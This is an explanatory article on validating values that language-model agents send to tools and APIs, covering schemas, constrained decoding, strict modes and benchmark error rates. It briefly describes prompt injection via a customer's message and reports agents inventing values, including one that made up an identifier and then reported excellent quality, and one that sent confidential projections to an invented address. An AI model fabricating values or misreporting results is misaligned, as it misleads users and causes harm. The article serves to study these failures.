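# Input validation when language-model agents call tools and APIs

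## What does input validation check, and what does it assume about the person filling in the form?

Input validation checks the data a program receives before the program acts on it. A bank's website refuses a payment date of 31 June, and a booking site refuses a return flight that leaves before the outward one. Guidance for web developers usually assumes that a person supplies the input. The *Input validation* page on MDN, a reference work for web developers, describes input as coming "typically from users via a web browser, and sometimes also from other applications".

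Those other applications now include agents, which are programs in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides which actions to take and carries them out through other software. The agent reaches that software through APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of operations that one program offers to others, such as looking up an order, sending a message, or issuing a refund. An operation that a developer connects to an agent is called a tool. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a request that names the tool and gives values for its parameters, the operation's named fields. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters that specifies their names, types, and permitted values, and which ones are required.

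The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol that connects agents to the servers behind their tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, whose schema has one required parameter, `location`, of type text. The agent's software first requests a list of tools from the server. The model selects `get_weather`, and the software sends the server that name with the value "New York". The server's answer (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back to the model, which uses it in its next step.

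Programs called APIs long before agents existed, but a human had decided in advance how they would fill in the fields. Gaikwad (2026) describes the difference in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*. A programmer reads the documentation once and writes code that makes all the later calls. An agent rereads the machine-readable description each time it plans a step, so the model generates the values anew for every call. (The document is a working draft by an independent author, circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard.) A value that fits the schema is well-formed, and a well-formed value that isn't what the task or the user called for is a value error.

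In a fictional example, a shop has an API operation, `refund(order_id, amount, currency, reason)`, which takes `amount` as a whole number of cents from 1 to 1,000,000, so the largest possible refund is $10,000.00. A customer paid $6,000.00 for an order, and the shop owes her a refund of $45.00, or 4,500 cents. The shop's agent calls `refund` with the right order, the right currency, a sensible reason and an amount of 450,000 cents, or $4,500.00, which is a hundred times too much.

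### Format and meaning

The standard division of validation comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers. According to its *C5* (2018), an application should check input first for syntactic validity and then for semantic validity. Input is syntactically valid if it has the expected form, such as exactly four digits for an account number. It is semantically valid if its value is also acceptable for the function and context in which it appears, such as a start date that comes before the end date.

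Sources draw the line between syntactic and semantic validation in different places. MDN counts a range check, which tests whether a number lies within set limits, as semantic. SAP, the business-software company, puts permitted ranges and permitted values under syntactic correctness, and reserves "semantic" for checks on the status of business records and on how one argument depends on another. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns in its entry on the subject that "input validation" has very different meanings to different people. SAP's usage is more helpful for tool calls, because a schema can express a range or a list of permitted values, and the harder problem is checking what a schema can't express. Semantic validation in this sense means checking that a value makes sense for the business, beyond its format.

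The refund passes validation under either definition. The number 450,000 is whole, so it passes the type check, and it lies between 1 and 1,000,000, so it passes the range check. The shop's server then applies a semantic rule, that a refund may not exceed what the customer paid, and 450,000 cents is less than the 600,000 paid. Together, the three checks would accept any whole number from 1 to 600,000 for this order, although only one of those numbers is right.

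The refund arguably also meets a stricter requirement in OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard*, a three-level list of requirements that organisations use to build and test applications. OWASP's *Introducing the 5.0 release of the ASVS* (2025) describes version 5.0 as the first major release in five years. From the second level upwards, this version requires combinations of related data items to be "reasonable according to the pre-defined rules". OWASP gives the example of a suburb that has to match its ZIP code. In the refund, the amount and the original payment are related items, and together they satisfy the shop's rule connecting them.

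The difficulty is that the shop's "pre-defined" rule about payments applies to every order, while the $45.00 is specific to one order. A rule that looked up the sum owed and compared it with `amount` would have stopped the call. The server's designers understandably left that rule out because they expected a clerk to compare the two amounts on the screen.

OWASP acknowledges that validation has limits, but the ones it discusses involve code hidden in valid input. A valid email address may contain a fragment of a database command, and a valid web address may contain a script. The remedy is to handle such text so that no program executes it. This does not help with the refund, because 450,000 is an ordinary number in a number field and contains no hidden command.

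### The browser and the server

A web application can check input both in the user's browser (client-side validation) and on the machine that carries out the request (server-side validation). HTML, the language of web pages, has built-in attributes for client-side checks, which let a designer give a box a minimum and a maximum, a step size, or a pattern that the text has to match. If the input fails, the browser shows an error message instead of submitting the form. MDN recommends such checks because they give the person immediate feedback and a chance to fix the problem. GitHub (2022) suggested that improving the user's experience is "arguably" the main job of input validation, which has a security role only on the server.

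The server cannot rely on the browser because the user controls it. *Client and server validation in web applications* (2017), a post on a developer's blog, gives two reasons: a request may not come from a form at all, and if it does, the user may have altered the page's code first. Security checks therefore have to run on the server or on another system that the operator trusts, as OWASP's guidance repeatedly states. Y-Security's *Test Business Logic Data Validation* (2023) describes how to test whether a server follows this rule: the tester intercepts the form's traffic, finds the fields that carry data like cost, and sends logically invalid values, such as an identifier that does not exist, which a sound server rejects.

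Some servers don't repeat the checks made in the page. The 2017 post attributes this partly to manual testing, because a missing check in the page leads to a bug report, while a missing check on the server is easy to forget. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, links 285 recorded cases to servers that relied on the client to protect them. That count doesn't show how common the mistake is, but it does show that the mistake has persisted despite advice against it.

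The advice is old and sound, but it assumes that whoever bypasses the page does so deliberately. This assumption is clearest in threat models, which are written accounts of what can go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and which defences answer it. *Tampering with Input*, a card for teams writing a threat model, begins with how hard it is for an attacker to modify the data they submit. Its example is an attacker who deletes all the data in a database table. MDN tells developers to watch for input that nobody could have produced through the page, such as a menu option that the menu never contained, and calls these failures "strong indicators that an attacker is deliberately crafting invalid input". The only other person GitHub mentions is an enthusiast who wants to use a service in a way its makers did not intend.

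This view assumes that honest users make their mistakes on the page, which can catch many of them, and that anyone who calls the server directly deserves suspicion. The refund agent doesn't fit these assumptions. It has the shop's permission to issue refunds, it normally calls the server directly, and nobody has tampered with its request, but the amount is wrong.

### What a form takes for granted

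Before the shop had an agent, a clerk issued the refunds. She opened the customer's order on a screen that showed $6,000.00 paid and $45.00 owed, with a box for the refund just below. The screen's designers could assume that whoever filled in the box could see the relevant record. But that display is part of the page. The `refund` operation behind it has four parameters, and none of them carries the amount owed.

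An agent has no such screen. It works from the text of the user's request, its tool descriptions, and the data returned by earlier calls. It may well have looked up the order already, which would put the $45.00 in that text, but the `refund` operation runs the same way if it hasn't. According to Gaikwad, the most important property of agents is that an API's description and the data it returns both become input to the agent's reasoning. This also makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A model may follow a line in a customer's message telling staff to refund the full price, while a clerk would most likely treat it as something the customer wrote.

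A form's designer can also rely on menus. The clerk chose the currency from a short list and could not enter one that the shop did not use. This protection can still work without the page if the developer writes the same list into the schema and the server enforces it. The page also filled in `order_id` when the clerk clicked on an order in the customer's history, so she did not have to type it. A fixed schema can describe what an order number looks like but cannot list each customer's orders, so the agent has to supply the number itself.

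Forms also assume that people work at a limited pace. A clerk has to open a page, read it, type and click, which limits how many refunds she can issue in an hour. OWASP wrote this assumption into version 4 of its verification standard. The requirement *Only business logic flow with all steps being processed*, which applied at all three levels, called for transactions whose steps took "realistic human time". Version 5.0 keeps a requirement for realistic human timing, but only at the third and strictest level. Simpson (2025), in the trade article *Why Input Validation for APIs Matters in the AI Age*, claims more broadly that API security "was designed with humans in mind", with techniques such as rate limiting modelled on ordinary human behaviour. The article offers no data for this, and the claim is too general, since much of the guidance concerns hostile callers who bypass the form, but both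 versions of the standard support it on timing. SoftwareMill, a software consultancy, notes in its review *What's new in ASVS 5.0* that the new version has no controls related to AI, so developers will find a rule against faster-than-human transactions but no guidance on handling legitimate callers that aren't human.

The person filling in the form sets the pace, so that pace disappears when software makes the calls. Gaikwad notes that agent traffic can arrive in bursts and often lacks the natural pacing of somebody at a keyboard. A server can limit the number of calls, but this does not restore the few seconds the clerk had to read the order in front of her.

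Designers expect mistakes from people who know the right value but fail to enter it. People often make such slips when filling in forms, such as dropping a digit, putting the month before the day or typing a letter where a number belongs. Format checks suit these slips well, and so does the usual response. OWASP (2018) advised developers to reject invalid data, tell users that what they entered was wrong and let them try again. This works because the person still has the right value in mind or on paper. MCP does something similar for agents. The server returns a validation error with an explanation, and the model can retry with adjusted values. But an error message about a range can only help the model choose a value inside that range. If the model did not have the right value to begin with, its second attempt may pass the check without being any more accurate than the first.

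Clerks can make the same mistake as the refund agent. A clerk who means to type 45.00 but leaves out the decimal point enters $4,500.00, and the type check, the range check and the comparison with the original payment all let it through, as they do for the agent. The shop then relies on the last assumption, that a person notices an absurd result. The clerk sees $4,500.00 in the box, directly under the $45.00 owed, and probably again on a confirmation page. This protection depends partly on the clerk's judgment and partly on the screen layout, which puts the two figures close enough together to make the mismatch obvious. An agent that calls `refund` directly doesn't see that layout.

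Under MCP's specification, servers "must" validate all tool inputs. Client software "should" bring the person back by showing the user the inputs before it makes the call and requesting confirmation for sensitive operations, but developers are free to do neither. Much also depends on what the confirmation contains. If the software simply displays the tool call, the user sees `amount: 450000`, with no dollar sign or decimal point, and without the $45.00 that made the clerk's mistake easy to spot.

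## Where do the values in a model's tool call come from?

A language model writes a tool call the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on its input and what it has already written, and the software running the model uses those probabilities to pick the next token. The finished call contains a value for each parameter but doesn't record where that value came from.

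The mistaken refund might have happened like this. The customer writes that her delivery arrived late and that the shop promised her some money back. The agent looks up her account, and the order system returns an order number, a payment of `600000` and an amount owed of `4500`. Both amounts are in cents, but the record doesn't label the unit. The model copies the order number into `order_id` and writes "late delivery" under `reason`, based on the customer's message. It sets `currency` to USD because the tool description gives that as the usual currency. It mistakes 4500 for dollars, multiplies by 100 to convert to cents, and writes 450000 under `amount`.

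### Five origins

In that call, the model copied the reason from the user and the order number from an earlier tool result, computed the amount, and used a default for the currency. A model can also invent a value, such as an order number when the lookup has failed.

A value copied accurately from the user can still be wrong, because the user may have given the wrong order number. It can also be in the wrong form. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes a finding by Luo and colleagues that, for requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, models often picked the right tool but wrote the values in the user's language, even though the tool expected English.

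Copying from an earlier result works well for identifiers, because the record holds the exact string. But the model can copy from the wrong field, as in the payment of `600000` instead of the `4500` owed, and an attacker may have written part of the result. A computed value needs both the right inputs and the right operation. For the refund, the model used the right input and multiplied correctly, but the number was already in cents and needed no conversion.

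Defaults can come from the schema, the developer's instructions or common values in the model's training data. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, prompts the model to fill any required field whose value it can't find with the schema's default or, if there is none, the first value on the list of permitted values. If a shop's schema listed EUR before USD and gave no default, a model following this rule would issue a refund in euros when it couldn't find the currency.

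Invented values can be hard to spot because they look like real ones. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case on a manufacturing platform where a user asked an agent about quality problems at "the bonding station". The agent had access to the right data but made up a plausible identifier for the station, so its query matched no rows. It took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The user saw only this conclusion, not the query, so the made-up identifier was harder to check than a made-up fact in the answer would have been.

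A value is grounded if someone can trace it to a permitted source, such as the user's request or the order record. Developers can choose how strictly to apply this test. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, includes a prompt for a checker that accepts only values that appear word for word in the permitted sources, so it rejects even typical defaults and "obvious" values that don't appear there. That rule would have caught 450000, which isn't in the order record. But it would also reject a correct 4500 if the record gave the sum as "$45.00", and it would accept 600000, which is in the record but is the wrong amount.

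### How constrained decoding works

Developers can prevent many malformed calls while the model is still writing them by using constrained decoding, which restricts the model's next-token choices so that its output must fit a schema. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

First, software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings of text are permitted. For the refund, the grammar would require an opening brace, the four parameter names with a value of the right type after each, and a closing brace. Then, before each new token, a program called a completion engine takes the text written so far and tries every token in the vocabulary as a continuation. It gives token *j* a mask value *m<sub>j</sub>* of 1 if the text could still grow into something the grammar permits,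 and 0 if it could not. The software sets the probability of every token with a 0 to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and picks the next token from what remains. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the model's original probability for token *j*, its new probability is

*p′<sub>j</sub>* = *m<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>k</sub> *m<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>*

Suppose the model has just written `"amount":` and gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin text such as "45.00". It gives 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to the digit 6. The schema requires a whole number, so the quotation mark gets a mask value of 0. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the 4 a probability of 0.75 and the 6 a probability of 0.25. The 4 is still three times as likely as the 6, so the mask has added no information about how much the shop owes.

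Two widely used programs, Outlines and XGrammar, prepare the rules in advance so that the engine doesn't have to test the whole vocabulary from scratch for each token. Chavan (2026) compared them in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and in most cases slowed the model by less than 4%, so the delay is little reason to avoid constrained decoding.

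### What strict modes guarantee

Anthropic offers constrained decoding for its Claude models as a "strict" mode for tools. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` on a tool guarantees that Claude's inputs will match the tool's schema. The Chinese edition of the page, *严格工具使用*, gives the example of a booking system that expects a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might send "two" or the text "2". With it, Anthropic writes, the response always contains the number 2, and developers no longer need to validate tool calls and retry them.

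That example slightly overstates what the mechanism can do. A grammar that requires a whole number would permit 3 as well as 2. Getting the right number depends on the model interpreting the request correctly, and the developer still needs a way to detect when it hasn't.

Strict modes also enforce only part of the schema language. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a list of the features that strict mode doesn't support in Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies. The list includes keywords that set a minimum or maximum for a number, require a multiple of some number, or limit the length of a text, as well as schemas that refer to themselves and references to outside files. AWS partly supports two other keywords. `pattern`, which describes the form of a text, can't use certain advanced features, and `minItems`, which sets the smallest permitted length of a list, can only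 be 0 or 1.

The refund tool needs one of the missing features. Its `amount` must be between 1 and 1,000,000, but Bedrock's decoder can enforce only that it is a whole number. The model can still write 0 or 5,000,000, so the server has to check the range.

A developer may or may not notice this gap. AWS immediately returns an error if a schema contains an unsupported feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that, in the related feature for fixed-format answers, most of the company's helper libraries remove constraints such as `minimum` and `maximum` before sending the schema. The helper that Anthropic recommends then validates the response, so the developer's limit is applied only after the model has written the answer.

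Lists of permitted values do work. An example in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* limits the number of travellers to between 1 and 6 by listing each value. This method is impractical for a field with many possible values, such as a refund that could be any of a million amounts.

### Can a constraint turn a rejected error into an accepted one?

Constrained decoding might cause a server to carry out wrong calls that it would otherwise have rejected. A model that has misinterpreted a request may produce a broken call, with a field missing or text in place of a number, and the server rejects it. If a constraint forces the same model to write a permitted call, the server carries it out even though it is wrong.

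Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested something very close to this on three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). Each model attempted 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and keeping track of who holds a key. In one condition, the prompt only asked for an answer in JSON, the text format that most tool calls use. In another, constrained decoding enforced the format. Ray's figures divide the outputs as follows.

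| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed, so a program would reject it | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Well-formed but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Well-formed and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |

Enforcing the format eliminated malformed outputs, but the share of well-formed wrong ones grew by about the same amount. The share of usable right answers stayed almost level, even though some of the malformed outputs had contained the right answer.

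In a second experiment, Ray gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every call was well-formed both with and without the constraint, so there were no rejected errors for the constraint to turn into accepted ones. Even so, the constraint reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid booking for 180 minutes. Ray attributes the drop to small models' limited capacity, which they have to divide between following the format and doing the task.

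The effect did not hold even for all three of Ray's small models. SmolLM2 became more accurate under the constraint because it wrote such poor JSON without it. In a smaller follow-up, models answered correctly 40.7% of the time when Ray let them reason freely before applying the format, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

Constraints mostly helped in other experiments. Chavan tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks and found that enforcing constraints made every output well-formed and generally made the content more accurate. Without the constraint, two models read prices from a receipt correctly but sent them as text ("4.98" instead of 4.98), which was rejected. The constraint blocked the quotation mark, so the models produced the correct number.

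Maninger and colleagues found a similar benefit for models that write code to call web APIs. On a set of artificial tasks, calls to operations or parameters that did not exist fell to zero. The average share of correct calls more than doubled, but only to 28% when the model had to choose the operation itself and 57% when the prompt supplied it. On 28 tasks from real projects, the average also rose, although 6 of 23 models did worse when they had to choose the operation.

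Two further papers support the same conclusion. The tables in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) show that small models mostly did better on a letter puzzle when their output was constrained. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) studies diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several passes. On one set of function calls, enforcing the constraint raised the accuracy of one such model, Dream, from 22.4% to 69.7%. The method guarantees that every output satisfies the constraint, so the remaining 30.3% were wrong despite satisfying it.

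How much a model gains from the constraint seems to depend on why its calls were failing. If the model has the right value but writes it in the wrong form, the constraint repairs the call. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models that already wrote only well-formed calls gained no accuracy from a schema. If the model hasn't worked out what to send, the constraint can produce a call that only looks complete. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search followed by an email. With the constraint, a 1-billion-parameter model made both calls with every required parameter and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

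Constraints can also affect whether a model makes a call at all. Lee asked models to choose one of ten tool names or "None" for requests where no tool was suitable, and compared free answers with answers restricted to those eleven options. The restriction reduced correct refusals in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. When a suitable tool existed, it improved the choice of tool in all six. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a comparable drop in correct refusals on the same benchmark, from 83.6% to 60.9% for one model, and suggests that a list of tool names pushes the model towards naming one. This is arguably a worse trade-off than the one Ray measured, because the constraint replaced a harmless refusal, which causes no action, with a choice of the wrong tool.

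Experiments therefore directly support the argument, but only for small models. Ray's largest model had 3 billion parameters and Lee's had 4 billion, and Lee's test involved no tool parameter values. Strict modes may have the same effect on the much larger commercial models behind many agents, but this is an inference. Those models make fewer format errors, so a constraint has fewer to convert.

### Required fields with no known value

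When a schema marks a parameter as required, constrained decoding prevents the call from ending without it. The constraints that Maninger and colleagues built, for example, stop a model from closing the list of parameters until it has supplied all the required ones. A model that lacks a value can ask the user for it before starting the call, but once it starts the call it has to write something, and the schema may not allow a value that means "unknown".

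Researchers had noticed that models invent missing values before strict modes became common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a 2024 study called NoisyToolBench, which gave models unclear instructions like those real users write. When a request left out a required parameter, the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for one. The study attributed this to models learning to predict the next token, since a plausible value is usually a good prediction.

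*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gives evidence that a required field can itself cause a model to invent a value. Usman showed thirteen models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The input didn't contain that information, so any definite answer was invented. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose. When the prompt included a schema with a required field for reply sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. When the schema also allowed the value `insufficient_evidence`, it never did.

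Most other models did worse. All nine open models tested invented reactions in every trial when the fields were required, and in 60% to 100% of trials even when `insufficient_evidence` was an option. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing, but only because it broke the required format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Constrained decoding would prevent such a response. Usman enforced the format on only five open models. These had already invented answers when the prompt merely asked for the schema, and they still did so in 98% to 100% of trials when the format was enforced.

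The type of field made a large difference. In a second test, Usman used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 cases, often with only a high priority and some earlier contacts as evidence. The list had no room for a remark that information was missing. The field for a customer quotation accepted any text, and there GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available.

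Usman is an independent researcher, the inputs were artificial, and the task was to fill in a report about a document, so the percentages don't carry over directly to tool calls. The difference between field types still applies to the refund. A model that doesn't know why the customer wants her money back can write "not stated" if `reason` accepts free text, but it has to pick a reason if the field only allows "late", "damaged" and "wrong item". The `order_id` field is riskier still. If it requires eight digits, a model that doesn't know the number can only complete the call by making one up, and that number may belong to somebody else's order.

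### Mistakes that people rarely make

Developers have started to adapt their checks to the kinds of values that models produce. Justin Poehnelt built a command-line interface (CLI), a program that people operate by typing commands, for Google's office software, Google Workspace. Drawing on that experience, he argues in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* that "Humans make typos, while agents hallucinate", and he pairs each mistake with a check.

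| Value | What a person does | What an agent does | Check in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Rarely mistypes a path that leads out of the folder | Makes up a path such as `../../.ssh`, which climbs out of the folder towards stored login keys | Works out the real location and keeps all output inside the current folder |
| Text | May paste in stray characters | Produces invisible control characters | Rejects every character with a code below 32 |
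| Identifier | Misspells it | Adds query text, as in `fileId?fields=name` | Rejects `?` and `#` |
| Encoded identifier | Almost never encodes it | Encodes it in advance, so that the software encodes it a second time | Rejects `%` |
| Part of a web address | Puts spaces in a file name | Puts in special characters from a made-up path | Encodes the characters when sending the request |

The last two rows use the encoding in which web addresses represent special characters as a percent sign and a two-digit code. `%2e%2e` stands for two dots, so a program that looks only for literal dots can miss an encoded path that leads out of the folder.

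These checks take little effort, and most of them suit identifiers and paths. The rule against control characters needs more care because line breaks and tabs also have codes below 32. If a developer applied it to the body of an email, it would reject any message with more than one paragraph.

Poehnelt's comparison is one developer's experience and includes no counts, so it can't show how often people or models make these mistakes. Readers raised objections in *You need to rewrite your CLI for AI agents* (justinwp, 2026), a discussion of the article on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. One called the approach "completely speculative" because nobody had measured whether it worked. Another doubted that people rarely mistype such paths, and a third was alarmed by the suggestion that human input had not needed validation before. A reader who defended the article took its point to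 be that people and models make different mistakes and therefore need different checks. That more modest claim doesn't depend on the missing counts, since a developer can test a tool with each of these values.

*Agent Hallucination Input Patterns*, a set of design guidelines from CLI Agent Spec that builds on Poehnelt's list, adds a mistake that matters for required fields. An agent may send the text "null" or "undefined" when it means that it has no value. A shop that checks only that `order_id` is text would accept "null" and look up an order with that ID.

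## How often are well-formed tool calls wrong?

Error rates vary across studies because researchers test different models on different tasks and count different things. In one difficult test based on realistic conversations, wrong values caused leading models of 2025 to fail about 3% to 6% of tasks. In a simpler simulated office, the best model tested in June 2026 did something harmful in 1.9% of tasks. Some studies designed to make agents fail report figures above 50%.

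Any estimate of how often well-formed tool calls are wrong has to separate calls that break the schema from calls with incorrect values. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a parameter called `region`, which takes a country's abbreviation. If a user asks about Australia and the agent writes "Australia", the value has the wrong form and the call fails. If the agent writes "US", the call succeeds but returns results for the wrong country.

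*Gecko* (2026) makes the same distinction among GPT-4o's mistakes on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. Human annotators separated calls that violated the schema from calls that fit it but made no sense for the request.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) divides BFCL errors more finely, into unreadable output, wrong types, invented names, missing parameters, unnecessary calls and incorrect values. The researchers consider the last two hard to detect by traditional means. They tested 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 750 short requests with clean schemas. Even on these, two of the larger models made the right call only about 85% of the time, with the remaining 15% or so including all types of error.

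The denominator matters as well. If an agent makes 100 calls and gets 10 wrong, 4 of them because of a wrong value, then value errors occur in 4% of its calls but account for 40% of its errors. Published studies use both kinds of percentage, and some use a share of tasks or test situations instead.

### Value errors in benchmark results

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations with four tasks each. They modelled the conversations on real user logs, in which people combine several requests, refer back to earlier messages and switch between tasks and small talk. Human annotators checked the calls that counted as correct. No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations.

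The researchers put each failed task into one error category and report each category as a share of all failures. Multiplying a category's share by a model's failure rate gives the percentage of the 1,024 tasks that the model failed for that reason.

| Model | All failed tasks | Wrong type | Invented parameter | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
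| Grok 4 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% |

Wrong values caused four to nine times as many failures as wrong types, but parameter errors together account for less than a quarter of each model's failures. The models more often refused a task, chose the wrong tool or made an unnecessary call. The error rate among calls to the right tool is probably somewhat higher than the last column suggests, because a model that picks the wrong tool has already failed, whatever values it supplies.

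Some tasks left out necessary information, so the right response was to ask the user for it. Claude 4 Sonnet handled 41.8% of these tasks correctly and GPT-5 handled 31.6%. Models often called a function instead of asking, which is consistent with the tendency to invent missing values described earlier.

Specialist tools can produce much higher rates. *BioTool* (2026) tested models on calls to biomedical databases. GPT-5.1 failed with a wrong value in 28.9% of test cases, an extra parameter in 34.9%, and a missing parameter in 5.0%, with some calls counted in more than one group. In one call, it gave "blastp" instead of "tblastn". Both are search programs in BLAST, a tool for finding similar biological sequences, but blastp compares proteins with proteins, while tblastn compares proteins with translated genetic sequences. A schema that lists both names would accept either.

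*Agent Seer* (2026) found a similar pattern in calls that its own software generated for seven MCP servers. It classified 360 faulty records by the weakest aspect of their arguments, which was inaccurate values in 223 records, format in 35 and type in 31. The software usually got names and types right but was less accurate with exact values, especially for optional parameters whose meaning was unclear.

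Agents still make calls that break the schema. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at one of the middle difficulty levels. MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times per task at a higher level. *AgentEscapeBench* classified failed calls by the server's error feedback, so these counts would miss a wrong value that the server accepted.

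### How IntenTest looks for misunderstandings

Most benchmarks use a fixed list of requests, so they may never test a particular parameter with a missing or impossible value. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *TAI3*) describes a framework that generates such requests from a tool's documentation. The paper applies it to 80 API operations with 233 parameters in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work.

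The framework adapts equivalence partitioning, an established method of software testing in which a tester groups inputs that a program should treat alike and tries one from each group. A language model divides what a user might say about each parameter into three categories:

- **Valid:** the request gives a usable value, and the agent should carry it out correctly.
- **Invalid:** the request asks for something the operation can't accept, and the agent should refuse or warn the user.
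- **Underspecified:** the request leaves out something essential, and the agent should ask.

It then splits each category into smaller groups. For the amount in a bill payment, a positive whole number and a positive sum with two decimal places are valid, zero and negative numbers are invalid, and a request with no amount is underspecified. The request in the refund example would also be underspecified, because the customer asked for "some money back", although the agent could find the amount in the order record.

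A smart lock shows how an agent can fail in each category. Its operation `GrantGuestAccess` has parameters for the guests, for whether their access is permanent, and for a start and end time. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini made these mistakes:

| Category | What the user asked for | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | One hour of access for Tom, starting at 10:00 the next morning | Wrote the date as 29 February 2022, which does not exist |
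| Invalid | Access every week | Granted permanent access |
| Underspecified | Access "tomorrow", with no hours | Granted access for the whole day |

An ordinary date check would catch the first mistake. The other two are harder to catch because the values are well-formed. In one, the operation can't express a weekly visit, so the agent should have told the user that it couldn't do this. Instead, it chose permanent access, which the operation allows, and a guest who was supposed to come once a week could open the door at any time. In the other, the agent treated "tomorrow" as a full day, which has a valid start and end in the right order. A server that sees only the finished call can't detect that the user never chose those hours.

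To find such cases, IntenTest writes one plain request for each group and then has a language model reword it in ways that might confuse the agent. One tactic replaces a date with a relative expression, and another splits an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to add it up. A model checks that each new version still means the same thing, and a small model ranks the versions by how likely they are to cause a mistake. The agent gets up to five attempts, and the framework records whether it made at least one error. For GPT-4o-mini, it found an error in the following shares of groups:

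| Domain | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 61.0% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Healthcare | 55.3% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Smart home | 72.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Logistics | 63.4% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Office | 64.0% | 57.3% | 74.0% |

Across this model and the two others in the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores ranged from 45.5% to 85.4%. The error rate per call is lower than these scores. If the five attempts were independent and equally difficult, an 18% chance of a mistake on each would produce a score of 63%. The framework also picked the wordings most likely to cause mistakes, so the rate for ordinary requests should be lower still.

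The scores also combine wrong values, failures to refuse and failures to ask, whether or not a server would have rejected the resulting call. Some of the rewordings are debatable too. One tactic for financial requests suggests the user's account might be an old one but leaves the account number unchanged. The framework treats the user's intent as the same, but a careful clerk might reasonably stop and check.

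Feng and colleagues also tried the method on stronger models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. These models made fewer errors than two open models with 70 billion parameters, but they are all old now. The researchers also transferred some requests by hand to Proxy AI, a commercial email assistant. In one, the user asked it to reply to Sarah with confidential financial projections. The inbox contained a message from Sarah Jones asking for them, but the agent wrote a new email and sent the projections to `sarah.johnson@example.com`, an address it had made up.

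### What causes each kind of parameter failure

IntenTest varies only what the user says, but an agent also relies on the tool's documentation and on the results of earlier calls. Xiong and colleagues changed all three to find out which failures each leads to. They collected runs from ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and three annotators sorted its mistakes into categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They then took 600 runs for each of four models, made 15 different changes to the inputs, and compared the new calls with the original correct ones.

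| Failure | What the agent does | Does it break the schema? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a parameter that the task needs | Only if the parameter is required | Missing descriptions or damaged tool results |
| Redundant information | Adds a setting that the user didn't ask for | No | Several changes, with no clear main cause |
| Hallucinated name | Makes up a parameter | Yes | The model itself |
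| Task deviation | Gives a value that doesn't suit the task, such as the wrong region, time or ID | No | Details missing from the user's request |
| Specification mismatch | Uses the wrong type, range or format | Yes, if the schema states the rule | Wrong types in the documentation |

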